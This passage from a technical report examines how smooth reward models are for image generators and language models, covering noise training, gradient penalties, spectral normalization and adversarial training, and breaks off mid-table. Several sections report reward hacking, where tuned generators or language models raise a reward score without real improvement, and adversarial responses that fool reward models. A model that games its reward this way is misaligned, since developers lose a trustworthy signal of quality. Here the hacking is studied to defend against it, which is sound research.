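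Even if 0.0025 were the true L, two unrelated latents, about 181 apart, could differ in score by at most 0.45. A pair with a margin of 0.1 would have a margin-to-Lipschitz ratio of 40, and the worst-case guarantee would hold up to σ = 0.16. For a margin of 0.01, it would hold up to σ = 0.016.

For ImageReward on its usual scale, a Lipschitz constant L of 0.0025 is probably too small. LPO raised the generator's average ImageReward score by 0.65. If the images before and after training are no further apart on average than unrelated latents (a distance of 181), then L must be at least 0.65/181, or 0.0036. This bound uses only average scores, so the true constant is likely to be much larger.

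### An experiment that would test the link

These studies measure accuracy, consistency between draws, or slopes, but none measures both the Lipschitz constant L and how often noise reverses clean rankings for the same reward models. An experiment that measured both would need several reward models with similar accuracy on clean pairs but different slopes, all scoring the same pairs. It would record each model's clean margins, then add noise at several levels, with many draws per pair, using both shared and independent noise. The main result would be the share of draws in which a model's ranking differs from its own clean ranking. Human labels would serve only to check that the models are similarly accurate.

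To measure the slope, one would record the largest and the root-mean-square gradient norm at the clean and noisy samples. One would also record how far noise shifts the average margin. The repeated scoring by Liu and colleagues took 100,000 evaluations of the reward model (1,000 pairs, two images per pair, and ten draws at each of five noise levels), so adding a backward pass to each would be manageable.

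One could then group pairs by their clean margin divided by the product of slope and noise size. If smoothness explains stability, pairs with the same value should flip about equally often, whichever model scored them, and the smoother models should have fewer flips overall. If models still differ after this adjustment, something else must be causing the difference, such as curvature or a shift in the average margin. A separate test would be to finish denoising each noisy sample many times and average the rewards to estimate V_t. This would show whether the rankings that stayed the same under noise were also the right ones for choosing between partially denoised images.

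## Encouraging smoothness with noise, in training and in scoring

Most of the reward models in the experiments above learned from noisy pairs. Adding noise to a network's inputs during training is an old way to make its outputs smoother, but for preference pairs the effect depends on whether the two samples receive the same noise. After training, averaging a model's scores over many noisy copies of a sample can also help.

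### Training on noisy pairs

One training step on a labelled pair goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise level t, for example uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε and form x_t^w = α(t)x_w + σ(t)ε and x_t^l = α(t)x_l + σ(t)ε. For independent noise, draw a separate ε for each sample.
3. Keep the label, so that x_t^w counts as the preferred sample.
4. Score both noisy samples and take the margin r(x_t^w, t) − r(x_t^l, t).
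5. Apply the preference loss to this margin and update the reward model's weights.

Liu and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026) both share the noise in step 2. They differ in step 5, where the 2025 paper uses the Bradley-Terry loss and the 2026 paper uses a loss that depends on t.

Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, point out that a network trained with noisy input effectively learns its target blurred by the noise, and that training must present the samples many more times to average the noise out. DiNa-LRM went through its training pairs only once, so any averaging had to come from similar pairs rather than from repeated noise draws on the same pair.

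### What small noise adds to the loss

Suppose the noise has a small size σ and doesn't shrink the samples (α = 1). Write m for the clean margin, g_w and g_l for the reward's gradients at x_w and x_l, and H_w and H_l for its matrices of second derivatives. To second order in σ, the noisy margin is

m + σ(g_w · ε_w − g_l · ε_l) + (σ²/2)(ε_w · H_w ε_w − ε_l · H_l ε_l)

The Bradley-Terry loss ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) has the slope −(1 − p) and the curvature p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. Now expand the loss around m and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε average to zero, and ε · Hε averages to the sum of the diagonal entries of H, written C here. This leaves

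average loss ≈ ℓ(m) + (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · S − (σ²/2) · (1 − p) · (C_w − C_l)

with S = ‖g_w‖² + ‖g_l‖² for independent noise and S = ‖g_w − g_l‖² for shared noise.

The method comes from Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). For networks that output a probability, he finds that adding small input noise amounts to penalizing squared gradients. His penalty matches the one above when the pair is treated as a single input and the margin as the quantity inside the logistic function. He assumes that the noise in different components of the input is uncorrelated, which holds for independent noise. Shared noise adds the same values to both halves of the input, which introduces the cross term −2g_w · g_l. Later work extends the expansion to noise in a network's weights (*Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, 2022) and hidden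 layers (*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, 2020).

The last term arises because smoothing changes the average score at x by about σ²C/2. This raises the score of a sample in a dip of the reward and lowers the score of a sample on a bump. The loss therefore falls if the winner is in a dip and the loser is on a bump, which has little to do with smoothness.

Bishop shows that this curvature term vanishes, to the same order in σ, once a flexible enough network reaches the minimum of the loss. Suppose that a share q of annotators prefer x_w. Averaging the term over their labels changes its weight from 1 − p to q − p, which is zero when the model's probability p equals q. The gradient penalty remains, with weight q(1 − q). But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the cancellation has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels. If the model fits each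 label separately, the curvature term keeps its full weight of 1 − p.

The gradient penalty gets weaker as the model ranks a pair more confidently. Its weight p(1 − p) is 0.18 at a margin of 1.2, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Small noise therefore mostly smooths the reward around pairs with similar scores, whose order is most at risk. However, a model can also shrink the penalty by scaling up all its scores.

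For the linear reward r(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, a pair with a margin of 1.2 has a clean loss of 0.263, and the penalty for independent noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.044. Multiplying every score by ten raises the squared gradients a hundredfold, but the weight p(1 − p) falls by a factor of about 29,000, so the formula gives a penalty of only 0.00015. The real increase is about 0.15, a thousand times as much. The noise reverses this pair in 4.5% of draws at either scale, and each reversal adds more to the loss when the scores are larger. The expansion misses these reversals because it is valid only when the noise hardly changes the margin. Noise therefore limits the scale of the scores if it is strong enough to reverse some pairs, but very weak noise barely limits it.

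### What shared noise leaves unpenalised

With shared noise, the penalty disappears whenever the reward has the same gradient at both samples, however steep it is. For example, adding a third input to the linear reward gives r(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1000x₃. If a pair differs only in x₁, shared noise moves both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the loss or push training to reduce the slope of 1,000. With independent noise at σ = 0.1, the margin would vary with a standard deviation of 141 around its clean value of 1.2, and the ranking would be nearly random.

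Shared noise penalises differences in slope. If x_w and x_l lie on opposite sides of a peak, with gradients of −1 and 1, S is 4 for shared noise and 2 for independent noise. Since the gradients differ by at most β‖x_w − x_l‖, training with shared noise encourages the reward to be nearly linear between the two samples, which protects the ranking under shared noise. Training with independent noise encourages small slopes, which protect the ranking under independent noise.

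The common practice of sharing the noise is therefore a weak way to lower L. This matters when the model is used differently from how it was trained. In step-level preference training, the candidates for the next denoising step usually contain different fresh noise. Reward guidance uses the gradient at a single sample, so nothing cancels. The guidance experiment by Liu and colleagues (2025) strongly favoured the reward trained on noised videos, but they trained it with shared noise. Its advantage may come from training on noisy latents at all, or from effects of strong noise that the expansion leaves out, rather than from a penalty on its slope.

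Using independent noise for some of the pairs would penalise the slopes as well. It would also weaken the training signal, because at high noise the random difference between the two draws is much larger than the difference between the samples.

Conditioning on the noise level weakens the penalty further, even with independent noise. The function r(·, t) only receives noise of the size set by t, so near t = 0 it receives almost none. At t = 0.01, the factor σ²/2 in the penalty is 0.00005. This fits the earlier finding that DiNa-LRM's lower bound on the slope was highest at t = 0.01. A reward model that doesn't take t as an input uses one function for every noise level, so strong noise would also constrain its scores for clean samples.

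### A loss that expects less certainty at high noise

Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust the loss to the noise level instead, through the Thurstone error variance of 2σ(t)² + 0.01 introduced earlier. The errors of the two samples add up, so the probability of the label is

P = Φ(margin / √(2 · (2σ(t)² + 0.01)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a score gap of 0.2, the denominator at t = 0 is 0.141 and the probability is 0.92. At t = 0.7 in rectified flow, the denominator is 1.41 and the probability is 0.56. To get back to 0.92 at that noise level, the model would need a gap of about 2.

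They then minimise the fidelity loss, 1 − √P, rather than the negative logarithm of P. This loss never exceeds 1, and its gradient approaches zero when the model confidently ranks a pair against its label. An inherited label that is plainly wrong therefore has little influence, whereas under the Bradley-Terry loss it would produce a gradient close to the maximum size.

It is unclear whether the calibrated variance makes the reward less steep. The loss encourages larger gaps mostly at high noise. At t = 0, a gap of 0.5 already makes the label almost certain, so widening it further barely reduces the loss. At t = 0.7, the gradient of the loss with respect to the same gap is about 60 times as large. DiNa-LRM's average margin did grow with noise in the repeated-scoring experiment, but the lower bound on the reward's slope also rose between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8. One can't tell how much of this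 the loss caused without the same measurements for a model trained with a fixed variance.

Dividing the margin by a number that depends only on t is the same as using a different temperature at each noise level. A network that can freely rescale its scores with t could cancel this adjustment completely without changing any ranking or margin-to-Lipschitz ratio. So if the calibrated variance helps, it must do so by affecting how training proceeds, for instance by changing how strongly each noise level influences the weights that all levels share.

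Liu and colleagues compared it with a fixed error variance of 0.25 per sample. They scored the test images either at a single noise level, t = 0.4, or at three levels combined, t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. In the combined case, the model computes one score from its internal features for all three noisy versions.

| Variance | Noise levels in scoring | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
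|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | one | 60.88% | 78.72% | 75.11% | 68.01% | 70.68% |
| fixed | three | 60.77% | 78.16% | 74.68% | 68.01% | 70.41% |
| calibrated | one | 60.34% | 82.13% | 75.04% | 68.43% | 71.49% |
| calibrated | three | 61.75% | 84.31% | 74.86% | 68.98% | 72.48% |

With one noise level, calibration raised the average from 70.68% to 71.49%. Almost all of this gain came from HPDv2, since the changes on the other three sets nearly cancel out. The gain is about as large as the 0.6 to 0.9 points lost when Liu and colleagues kept the calibrated variance but drew the training noise levels from a non-uniform distribution. Calibration also changes the overall amount of assumed error, because the calibrated variance averages 0.68 over uniformly drawn t.

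Combining three noise levels lowered the average slightly with the fixed variance and raised it by a full point with the calibrated one. Liu and colleagues suspect that calibration leads the model to learn complementary features at different noise levels. That would improve accuracy without making the reward smoother at any level.

### Consistency penalties

A consistency penalty asks the reward model directly for similar scores on a sample and its perturbed copy. One adds to the preference loss a term such as

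λ · (r(x + δ) − r(x))²

where δ is random noise of size σ and λ sets the weight. By the same expansion as before, this term averages to about λσ²‖∇r(x)‖² when the noise is small. It is thus an indirect form of the gradient penalty, which computes the gradient itself. Unlike training on noisy pairs, it penalises each sample's slope even if the pair shares its noise, and it doesn't fade on confident pairs. It also needs no labels, so one can apply it to any sample.

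Keeping scores similar under noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable order. The linear reward 3x₁ + 4x₂ keeps the order of every pair when both inputs receive the same noise, but with σ = 0.1 the squared change in each score averages 0.25. Dividing all scores by 100 cuts the penalty by a factor of 10,000 but prevents no reversals. The preference loss has to keep the margins large, and whether combining it with the penalty raises the margin-to-Lipschitz ratio depends on λ.

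If only the order matters, one can penalise the change in the margin instead of the change in each score. With shared noise, the penalty is about σ²‖g_w − g_l‖², so any slope that the two samples share adds nothing to it. A looser version would penalise the margin only when it drops below a positive threshold.

For a noise-conditioned model, the perturbed copy could be the noisy sample x_t, scored at its own noise level. If the clean score r(x_0, 0) stays fixed during the update, this squared penalty trains the noisy score towards V_t for that clean reward. If both scores can change, the model can also reduce the penalty by making its clean scores less informative, because noise hides fine distinctions between clean samples.

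### Averaging over noise when scoring

One can also leave the reward model as it is and use the smoothed reward r_σ(x), the average of r(x + σε) over the noise. This is the idea behind randomized smoothing, a method for making classifiers robust. It works for any bounded function, as *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) notes. If r always lies between −B and B, the Lipschitz constant of r_σ is at most

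B√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8B/σ

This is because the slope of r_σ along a unit vector u equals the average of r(x + σε)(u · ε), divided by σ. Since |r| is at most B, the slope is at most B/σ times the average of |u · ε|, which is √(2/π) because u · ε is a standard Gaussian. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the equivalent constant for functions between 0 and 1, and observes that it gets smaller if the original function is itself Lipschitz. Even a reward that jumps from −B to B, which has no finite L, becomes smooth, with a maximum slope equal to the bound.

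Since no margin can exceed 2B, the largest margin-to-Lipschitz ratio this bound can guarantee is about 2.5σ. A sharper result, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains in a review of certified robustness, can guarantee a larger ratio. If the smoothed reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, applying the inverse of the standard normal CDF Φ gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With B = 1 and smoothed scores of 0.8 and −0.8, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, and the order holds as long as each sample moves by less than 1.28σ, compared with 1.00σ under the simpler bound.

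Neither distance is large compared with the noise. In 16,384 dimensions, adding the same noise once more moves a sample by about 128σ, a hundred times the distance the worst-case guarantee covers. The guarantee applies to the ranking by r_σ, which may differ from the ranking by r.

Averaging removes detail finer than σ. A wave sin(kx) in the reward keeps its shape, but its height shrinks by a factor of exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a wave that repeats every 0.63 units keeps 61% of its height, and one that repeats every 0.21 units keeps about 1%. This helps if the fine pattern is an error, like the rapidly oscillating term in the earlier guidance example, but does harm if people care about the detail, such as skin texture or the legibility of small text. A reward model trained only on clean samples also scores noisy inputs unreliably, and averaging many of those scores gives a stable but still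 unreliable score.

The average also takes many evaluations because it has no closed form. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) describes the usual approach of estimating it from random draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 draws are enough to estimate the smoothed score of one sample to within 0.1B with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension. A reward whose scores vary less needs fewer draws. At t = 0.4, DiNa-LRM's score for one image has a standard deviation of 0.155, so with independent draws a smoothed margin of 0.05 would be two standard errors from zero after about 77 draws per image. That may be acceptable for comparing a few finished images, but it takes a lot of compute at every step of training a generator. The Lipschitz guarantee applies to the exact average, and an estimate from a fixed set of draws can still be as steep as the original reward.

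### Flattening the reward while training a generator

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes an approach that needs less computation than averaging. Kim and Sim study methods that train an image generator by following the gradient of a reward through the generated image. These methods are prone to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the images don't get better. Kim and Sim compare this to an adversarial attack on a classifier, where a tiny change to an image produces a large change in the output. To counter this, they replace the reward of an image with the lowest reward of any image within a small distance ρ of it.

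Kim and Sim approximate this minimum by moving the image a single step of length ρ against the reward's gradient. They also shift the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and apply the image step to the image generated with the shifted weights. They then use the gradient at this lower-reward point to update the generator's original weights. They don't retrain the reward model, because a robust one would need a more expressive network and more labelled data. They mention Gaussian averaging as an alternative but chose the single step for efficiency.

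Taking the lowest score within a distance ρ, instead of the average, can keep a generator away from isolated peaks, but it doesn't provide a Lipschitz bound. It removes a peak much narrower than ρ but leaves the slope of a linear reward unchanged. It only shifts the jump in a step-shaped reward by ρ, so L remains infinite.

To test the link between steepness and hacking, Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximise the reward model HPSv2 and tracked how far the reward fell within distance ρ of the generated images. This drop, or sharpness, correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. The measurements were taken over the course of training, so sharpness and the two scores may each have changed simply because the generator moved away from its starting point.

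The supplement reports the effect of each perturbation separately. The ImageReward scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with four existing methods, all trained on HPSv2.

| Tuning method | Unmodified | Image step only | Weight step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
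| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Using both steps together gave the best score every time. (The main paper's results table lists 1.452 for DRTune with both steps, but its text agrees with the 0.903 here.) The image step, the one that concerns the reward's smoothness, helped in all four cases, but it did not improve every measure. DRTune's PickScore fell from 21.91 to 21.83 with either step alone.

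AlignProp shows the clearest sign of hacking. In the main paper, tuning raised its HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With both steps, PickScore rose to 21.53 and HPSv2.1 to 32.02. The method evidently made training on the target reward much more effective, so less hacking can't be the only reason PickScore improved.

In a study with larger generators, 17 people preferred the images from the modified training in 57% to 68% of comparisons, though Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions. Drift from the original generator, measured by FID (how much two collections of images differ), fell from 76 to 49 with ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

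The best value of ρ was 0.01, though values ten times larger or smaller did almost as well. In the paper's formula, ρ is the length of the whole step, so 0.01 comes to about 0.00001 per number in a 512 by 512 image. Because the step follows the gradient, it changes the score about as much as a typical draw of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01. The results therefore support smoothing a reward at a very fine scale, but they don't provide evidence about rankings at t = 0.4 or 0.8.

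Some reward hacking doesn't depend on sharp peaks. When Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised a generator against DiNa-LRM for long enough, it began adding people to scenes that didn't need them and drifting towards an anime style. A reward can rise gently towards people or anime across the whole space of images, and neither noise nor flattening would remove that preference. Liu and colleagues delayed the problem by penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour.

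## Limiting the reward model's gradient directly

Training with noise penalises a reward model's gradient only indirectly, and shared noise can leave a steep gradient untouched. Other methods measure the gradient during training and penalise it, build the network from layers that can't increase the distance between inputs, or train on the small changes that disrupt a ranking most. Only some of these methods bound the Lipschitz constant L.

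### Penalising the gradient at sampled points

A gradient penalty adds a term to the preference loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ · average of max(0, ‖∇r(z)‖ − k)²

Here z is a point in the input space, k is the steepest slope that goes unpenalised, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With k = 1 and λ = 10, the linear reward 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose gradient norm is 5, gets a penalty of 160. This is far larger than a typical Bradley-Terry loss such as 0.26, so training would flatten the reward. The original version, from work on image generators, leaves out the maximum and penalises (‖∇r(z)‖ − k)², so it also steepens slopes below k.

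Updating the weights requires differentiating a penalty that already contains a gradient. The program computes the score, works backwards to get the gradient with respect to the input, and then works backwards through both computations to find how the weights affect the gradient's length. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the score and two for the backward pass. By a rough count, penalising the gradient at the same samples raises this to six, and penalising it at separate points raises it to nine. Memory use also grows because the intermediate results of the first backward pass must be kept.

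Ackermann and colleagues avoid differentiating twice when they penalise the gradient with respect to a language model's weights. They compute the ordinary gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, then divide the difference by the size of the shift. A similar shortcut works for the gradient of a reward r with respect to its input. Let u be the direction of that gradient at z. For a small step h, the ratio [r(z + hu) − r(z)]/h is close to the gradient norm, so one can penalise the ratio instead, holding u fixed. This penalty needs only first derivatives, though it saves little computation.

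The penalty constrains the reward only at the points z and, to some extent, near them. The earlier ramp-shaped reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1, so L = 10. For the pair at 10 and −10, the gradient is zero at both samples, so a penalty there has no effect. If z is instead a random point on the line between them, it lands on the ramp with probability 0.5%, so a batch of 64 such pairs includes a point on the ramp only 27% of the time.

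### Evidence from imitation learning

In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tested gradient penalties on a reward learned from demonstrations instead of preferences. A network D learns to tell an expert's actions from those of a simulated robot. The robot's reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher when D classifies the robot's actions as the expert's. The method is "off-policy", meaning it also learns from the robot's stored past experience. Each task came with ten demonstrations, thinned to about 50 steps each.

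Without a penalty, the robots collected almost no reward. Spectral normalization, which limits the network layer by layer, helped slightly, and randomly softening the labels helped considerably, but both fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, the robots performed close to the expert's level. When the method learned only from fresh experience, the penalty was not essential, and in two of five tasks the robots reached their best performance sooner without it.

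Blondé and colleagues also discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents. It confirmed that limiting the reward's slope helps, but found that weight decay and dropout, two general-purpose regularisers, often worked equally well. These can also reduce the slope, so smoothness may still explain the benefit, but an explicit penalty looks less essential.

Blondé and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better at points on lines between the robot's samples and the expert's than at points scattered around either. The scattered points had noise with a variance of 10 in every coordinate, although the observations only ranged from −5 to 5, so many of them fell far from anything the robot would do. They then checked the gradient at the actions the robots actually took, using an index that equals 1 where the gradient is within the limit and approaches 0 where it far exceeds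 the limit. The index was close to 1 with points on the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with scattered points, and near 0 without a penalty. Settings with a higher index also had higher returns, although moving the penalty may have changed the reward in other ways.

For a noise-conditioned reward model, this suggests penalising the gradient at noisy samples from every noise level at which the model will be used. The penalty should also apply to the final score. Blondé and colleagues penalised the gradient of D, but the slope of their reward is D's slope divided by 1 − D. If D's slope is limited to 1, the reward's slope can still reach 2 where D = 0.5 and 10 where D = 0.9.

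The paper's theory concerns the value of an action, which is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant L, one step of the environment stretches differences by a factor of at most A, and the robot's policy stretches them by a factor of at most B. For a task without a time limit, the paper bounds the value's Lipschitz constant by L/√(1 − γ²C), where C = A² · max(1, B²) and γ²C < 1.

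This bound is too small. The proof replaces the squared length of a sum of gradients with the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the gradients point the same way. For example, if a state never changes and the reward equals the state, then A = 1, B = 0 and L = 1. With γ = 0.9, the value is ten times the state, so its slope is 10, but the formula allows only 2.3. The triangle inequality gives the bound L/(1 − γA√(1 + B²)), which equals 10 here and applies whenever the denominator is positive. The corrected bound still supports the paper's claim that a smooth reward keeps the value smooth, but under stricter conditions and with a larger constant.

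### Recent reward models

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises slopes between real observations, without computing a gradient. It starts from a vision-language model that rewards a robot for making the scene look like a written goal. The method first divides scores and states by their averages. Then, for each pair of states among several consecutive ones, it divides the difference in score by the distance between the states and penalises the squared deviation of this ratio from 1. In MountainCar, a simple simulated driving task, fine-tuning with this penalty reduced the distance between the learned and true rewards from 0.31 to 0.23, on a measure that ignores differences in scale.

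The penalty is stricter than a Lipschitz condition because it also penalizes ratios below 1. No reward can avoid it on three states that are all the same distance apart, since three numbers can't all differ by the same amount. It therefore works best when the states lie roughly along a path towards the goal. Koussios and colleagues didn't use it for their two robot-manipulation tasks, and they warn that it is poorly suited to high-dimensional states dominated by noise. Their reward model doesn't learn from preferences.

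Some preference reward models use milder forms of smoothing. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises squared differences between a language reward model's scores at neighbouring tokens of a response. This limits how abruptly the score changes within a response, but not how much it differs between responses. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million human votes, with pixel noise and random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation added to the images. The stated aim is robustness to low-level image statistics. Neither technique bounds L.

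### Bounding every layer

A bound on the gradient that holds for every input has to come from the network's structure. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives such a bound, and a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by this value, so that every factor in the product equals 1. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses it to limit the Lipschitz constant of a walking robot's controller. The method adds little computation, because a few multiplications by the matrix and its transpose are usually enough to estimate the singular value.

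The product can be far above the true L, so normalising the layers may flatten the reward more than intended. In the earlier two-layer ReLU network, normalising lowers the bound to 1 and the true constant to 0.70. In the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux measured, the same normalisation (with the biases scaled to match) would reduce the slope from about 17.1 to about 0.0009. Further training could use more of the allowed slope, but it would start from a nearly flat reward.

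Layers built to be 1-Lipschitz reduce this waste. Their matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect the input without changing its length. ReLU would still discard the negative numbers, so designers often replace it with an operation that keeps every number and sorts them within pairs. The gradient can then keep its full length through every layer.

Convolutions and residual connections also need bounds. A 3 by 3 convolution uses each pixel in up to nine patches, so its Lipschitz constant can be up to three times the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. If the layer has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and a stack of 24 such blocks can have a constant of nearly 17 million. Averaging the input and output instead of adding them keeps the constant from exceeding 1.

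Many preference reward models start from a pretrained network, often the image generator. Normalising its layers changes what they compute and may destroy its useful features. Normalising only a new scoring layer preserves those features but doesn't limit the gradient of the network beneath it.

### Why attention is harder to bound

Recent reward models mostly use transformers, which contain attention layers. An attention layer replaces each token (a vector for a word or image patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so a small change in one token can shift the weights among tokens whose vectors are far apart.

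Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An example with three numbers as tokens, x₁, z and −z, shows why. Let the attention weights for x₁ be proportional to exp(x₁ · token). At x₁ = 0 the weights are equal, and the weighted average of the tokens is 0. If x₁ rises slightly, weight moves from −z to z, and the average rises at a rate of (1 + 2z²)/3. This rate is 1 at z = 1, 67 at z = 10 and 6,667 at z = 100, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. Spectral normalization can't fix this, because the steepness depends on the size of the tokens as well as the weight matrices.

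Bounded inputs limit the slope, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* adds that weight decay and clipping keep the network's weights bounded during training. A normalisation layer before the attention layer also keeps the tokens bounded, but its own slope is steep where a token's entries are nearly equal, and can reach about 316 with the usual stabilising constant of 0.00001. A transformer reward may therefore have a finite L that is far too large to guarantee any ranking.

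Kim and colleagues also proposed a form of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant, with weights based on the distances between tokens. In the example, weights proportional to exp(−distance²) would give the tokens at z = 10 and −10 almost no influence on a token at 0. A pretrained model would have to be retrained to use this form, so for existing transformer reward models, a local bound or an estimate from sampled gradients is more realistic.

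### Training on the most harmful changes

Adversarial training doesn't penalise the gradient. It looks for a small change that harms the ranking and trains on the changed pair:

1. Choose a largest allowed movement ρ for each sample.
2. Move x_w a short step in the direction that lowers its score, and x_l a short step in the direction that raises its score.
3. If either sample has moved further than ρ, bring it back to that distance. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
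4. Apply the preference loss to the changed pair, with the original label, and update the weights.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent. With ten search steps, each training step costs nearly eight times as much as usual.

When ρ is small, the search lowers the margin to about

m − ρ(‖g_w‖ + ‖g_l‖)

where m is the clean margin and g_w and g_l are the gradients at the two samples. For a pair with a margin of 1.2 under the linear reward 3x₁ + 4x₂, a search with ρ = 0.1 lowers the margin to 0.2 and raises the loss from 0.263 to 0.598. The model can't escape by enlarging all its scores. If the search reverses a pair, larger scores make the loss worse.

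Random noise changes the score much less than such a search does, because little of the noise lies along the gradient. For a linear reward on a latent with d = 16,384 dimensions, a step along the gradient changes the score about √d = 128 times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

Suppose such a linear reward has L = 1 and gives a pair a margin of 0.5. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 moves each sample by about 12.8 but reverses the pair's order in only 1 of about 5,000 draws. Moving each sample just over 0.25 in the worst direction, about a fiftieth as far, always reverses the order. That is a change of about 0.002 per number in the latent. A reward model's rankings can therefore survive nearly all random noise in a test even when its L is far too large for a worst-case guarantee.

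The relevant test depends on how developers use the reward. Inherited labels concern random noise, so a model can be adequate for them without being robust to an adversarial search. Reward guidance and some methods of tuning generators follow the reward's gradient, so they are much more like that search. Passing an adversarial test still doesn't prove a bound, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst change.

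A small change to the input is harder to define for text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on adversarial changes, including some found by projected gradient descent. For several kinds of edit, it counts a failure whenever a single edit raises the score of a rejected response. This is stricter than checking the ranking, since the rejected response may still score below the preferred one.

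In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the change be small. They trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Some of these responses had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. They labeled about 1,000 of the model's responses as worse than ordinary ones, added the pairs to the preference data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

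In a controlled test, this attack fooled the original reward model on all 128 prompts, while an attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 19%. No synonym attack met the stricter criterion of producing a truly poor response with an above-average score. Language models tuned against the retrained reward models could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Bukharin and colleagues thus corrected serious errors far from the original data, which a Lipschitz bound would not have detected, but their method gives no information about the slope near an ordinary response.

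### Whether smoothness costs accuracy

A reward with a small L can't express strong preferences between similar samples. With L = 1 and two samples 0.5 apart, the margin is at most 0.5, so a Bradley-Terry model can't give the preferred sample a probability above about 0.62. If annotators almost always agree about the pair, the model's loss on that pair can't fall below about 0.47.

But this limit depends on the units of the scores. Dividing every score by a temperature of 0.1 before applying the Bradley-Terry formula allows a margin of 5, which gives a probability of 0.99. The reward still has L = 1, and its ranking hasn't changed. Béthune and colleagues similarly show that classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit arbitrarily complicated boundaries between classes, and that loss settings such as the temperature control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

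Rescaling a reward never changes its rankings, so a limit on L alone does not reduce pairwise accuracy. The temperature affects which pairs training concentrates on. At a temperature of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 still contributes 38% of its maximum gradient, so training keeps widening the margins of pairs that are already ranked correctly. This favours large margins relative to L. At 0.1, the figure is under 1%, which favours accuracy because more of the training signal comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

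Limiting the gradient still has a drawback when people care about small details, such as a sixth finger or a misspelt word on a sign. If two latents are unrelated in 1% of their numbers and identical elsewhere, they are a tenth as far apart as two wholly unrelated latents, so the largest margin the limit allows between them is also a tenth as large, whatever the temperature. Suppose two samples lie 0.5 apart and 95% of annotators prefer one of them. Matching this share requires a margin of 2.94 after dividing by the temperature, and so a slope of at least 5.9 on that scale. A penalty that keeps the slope below this makes the model underrate the preference, and a strong penalty may make it ignore the detail.

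The earlier midpoint argument also rules out protecting such a pair against every movement of 0.25 or more. Developers must choose between a reward that reflects the detail and one that hardly changes when noise hides it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* acknowledges a similar trade-off for tokens that carry substantial information and proposes tuning the penalty's weight to manage it.

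Some image rewards separate similar images poorly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples in which CLIP and HPS-v2.1 assign nearly the same score to different images for one prompt. Some methods for tuning generators divide the scores of a prompt's images by their standard deviation. If that is 0.01, the division makes the reward 100 times as steep. The paper argues that this leads the generator to optimize for spurious differences and eventually to hack the reward. Limiting the raw score's slope helps little, because the division restores the steepness. Preventing this would require limiting the slope after the division or keeping the divisor from becoming too small.

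### Choosing a method and checking the result

The costs below are rough counts for training, compared with an ordinary step.

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | typical slope, or slope differences if the pair shares its noise | near training samples, without a guarantee | almost none |
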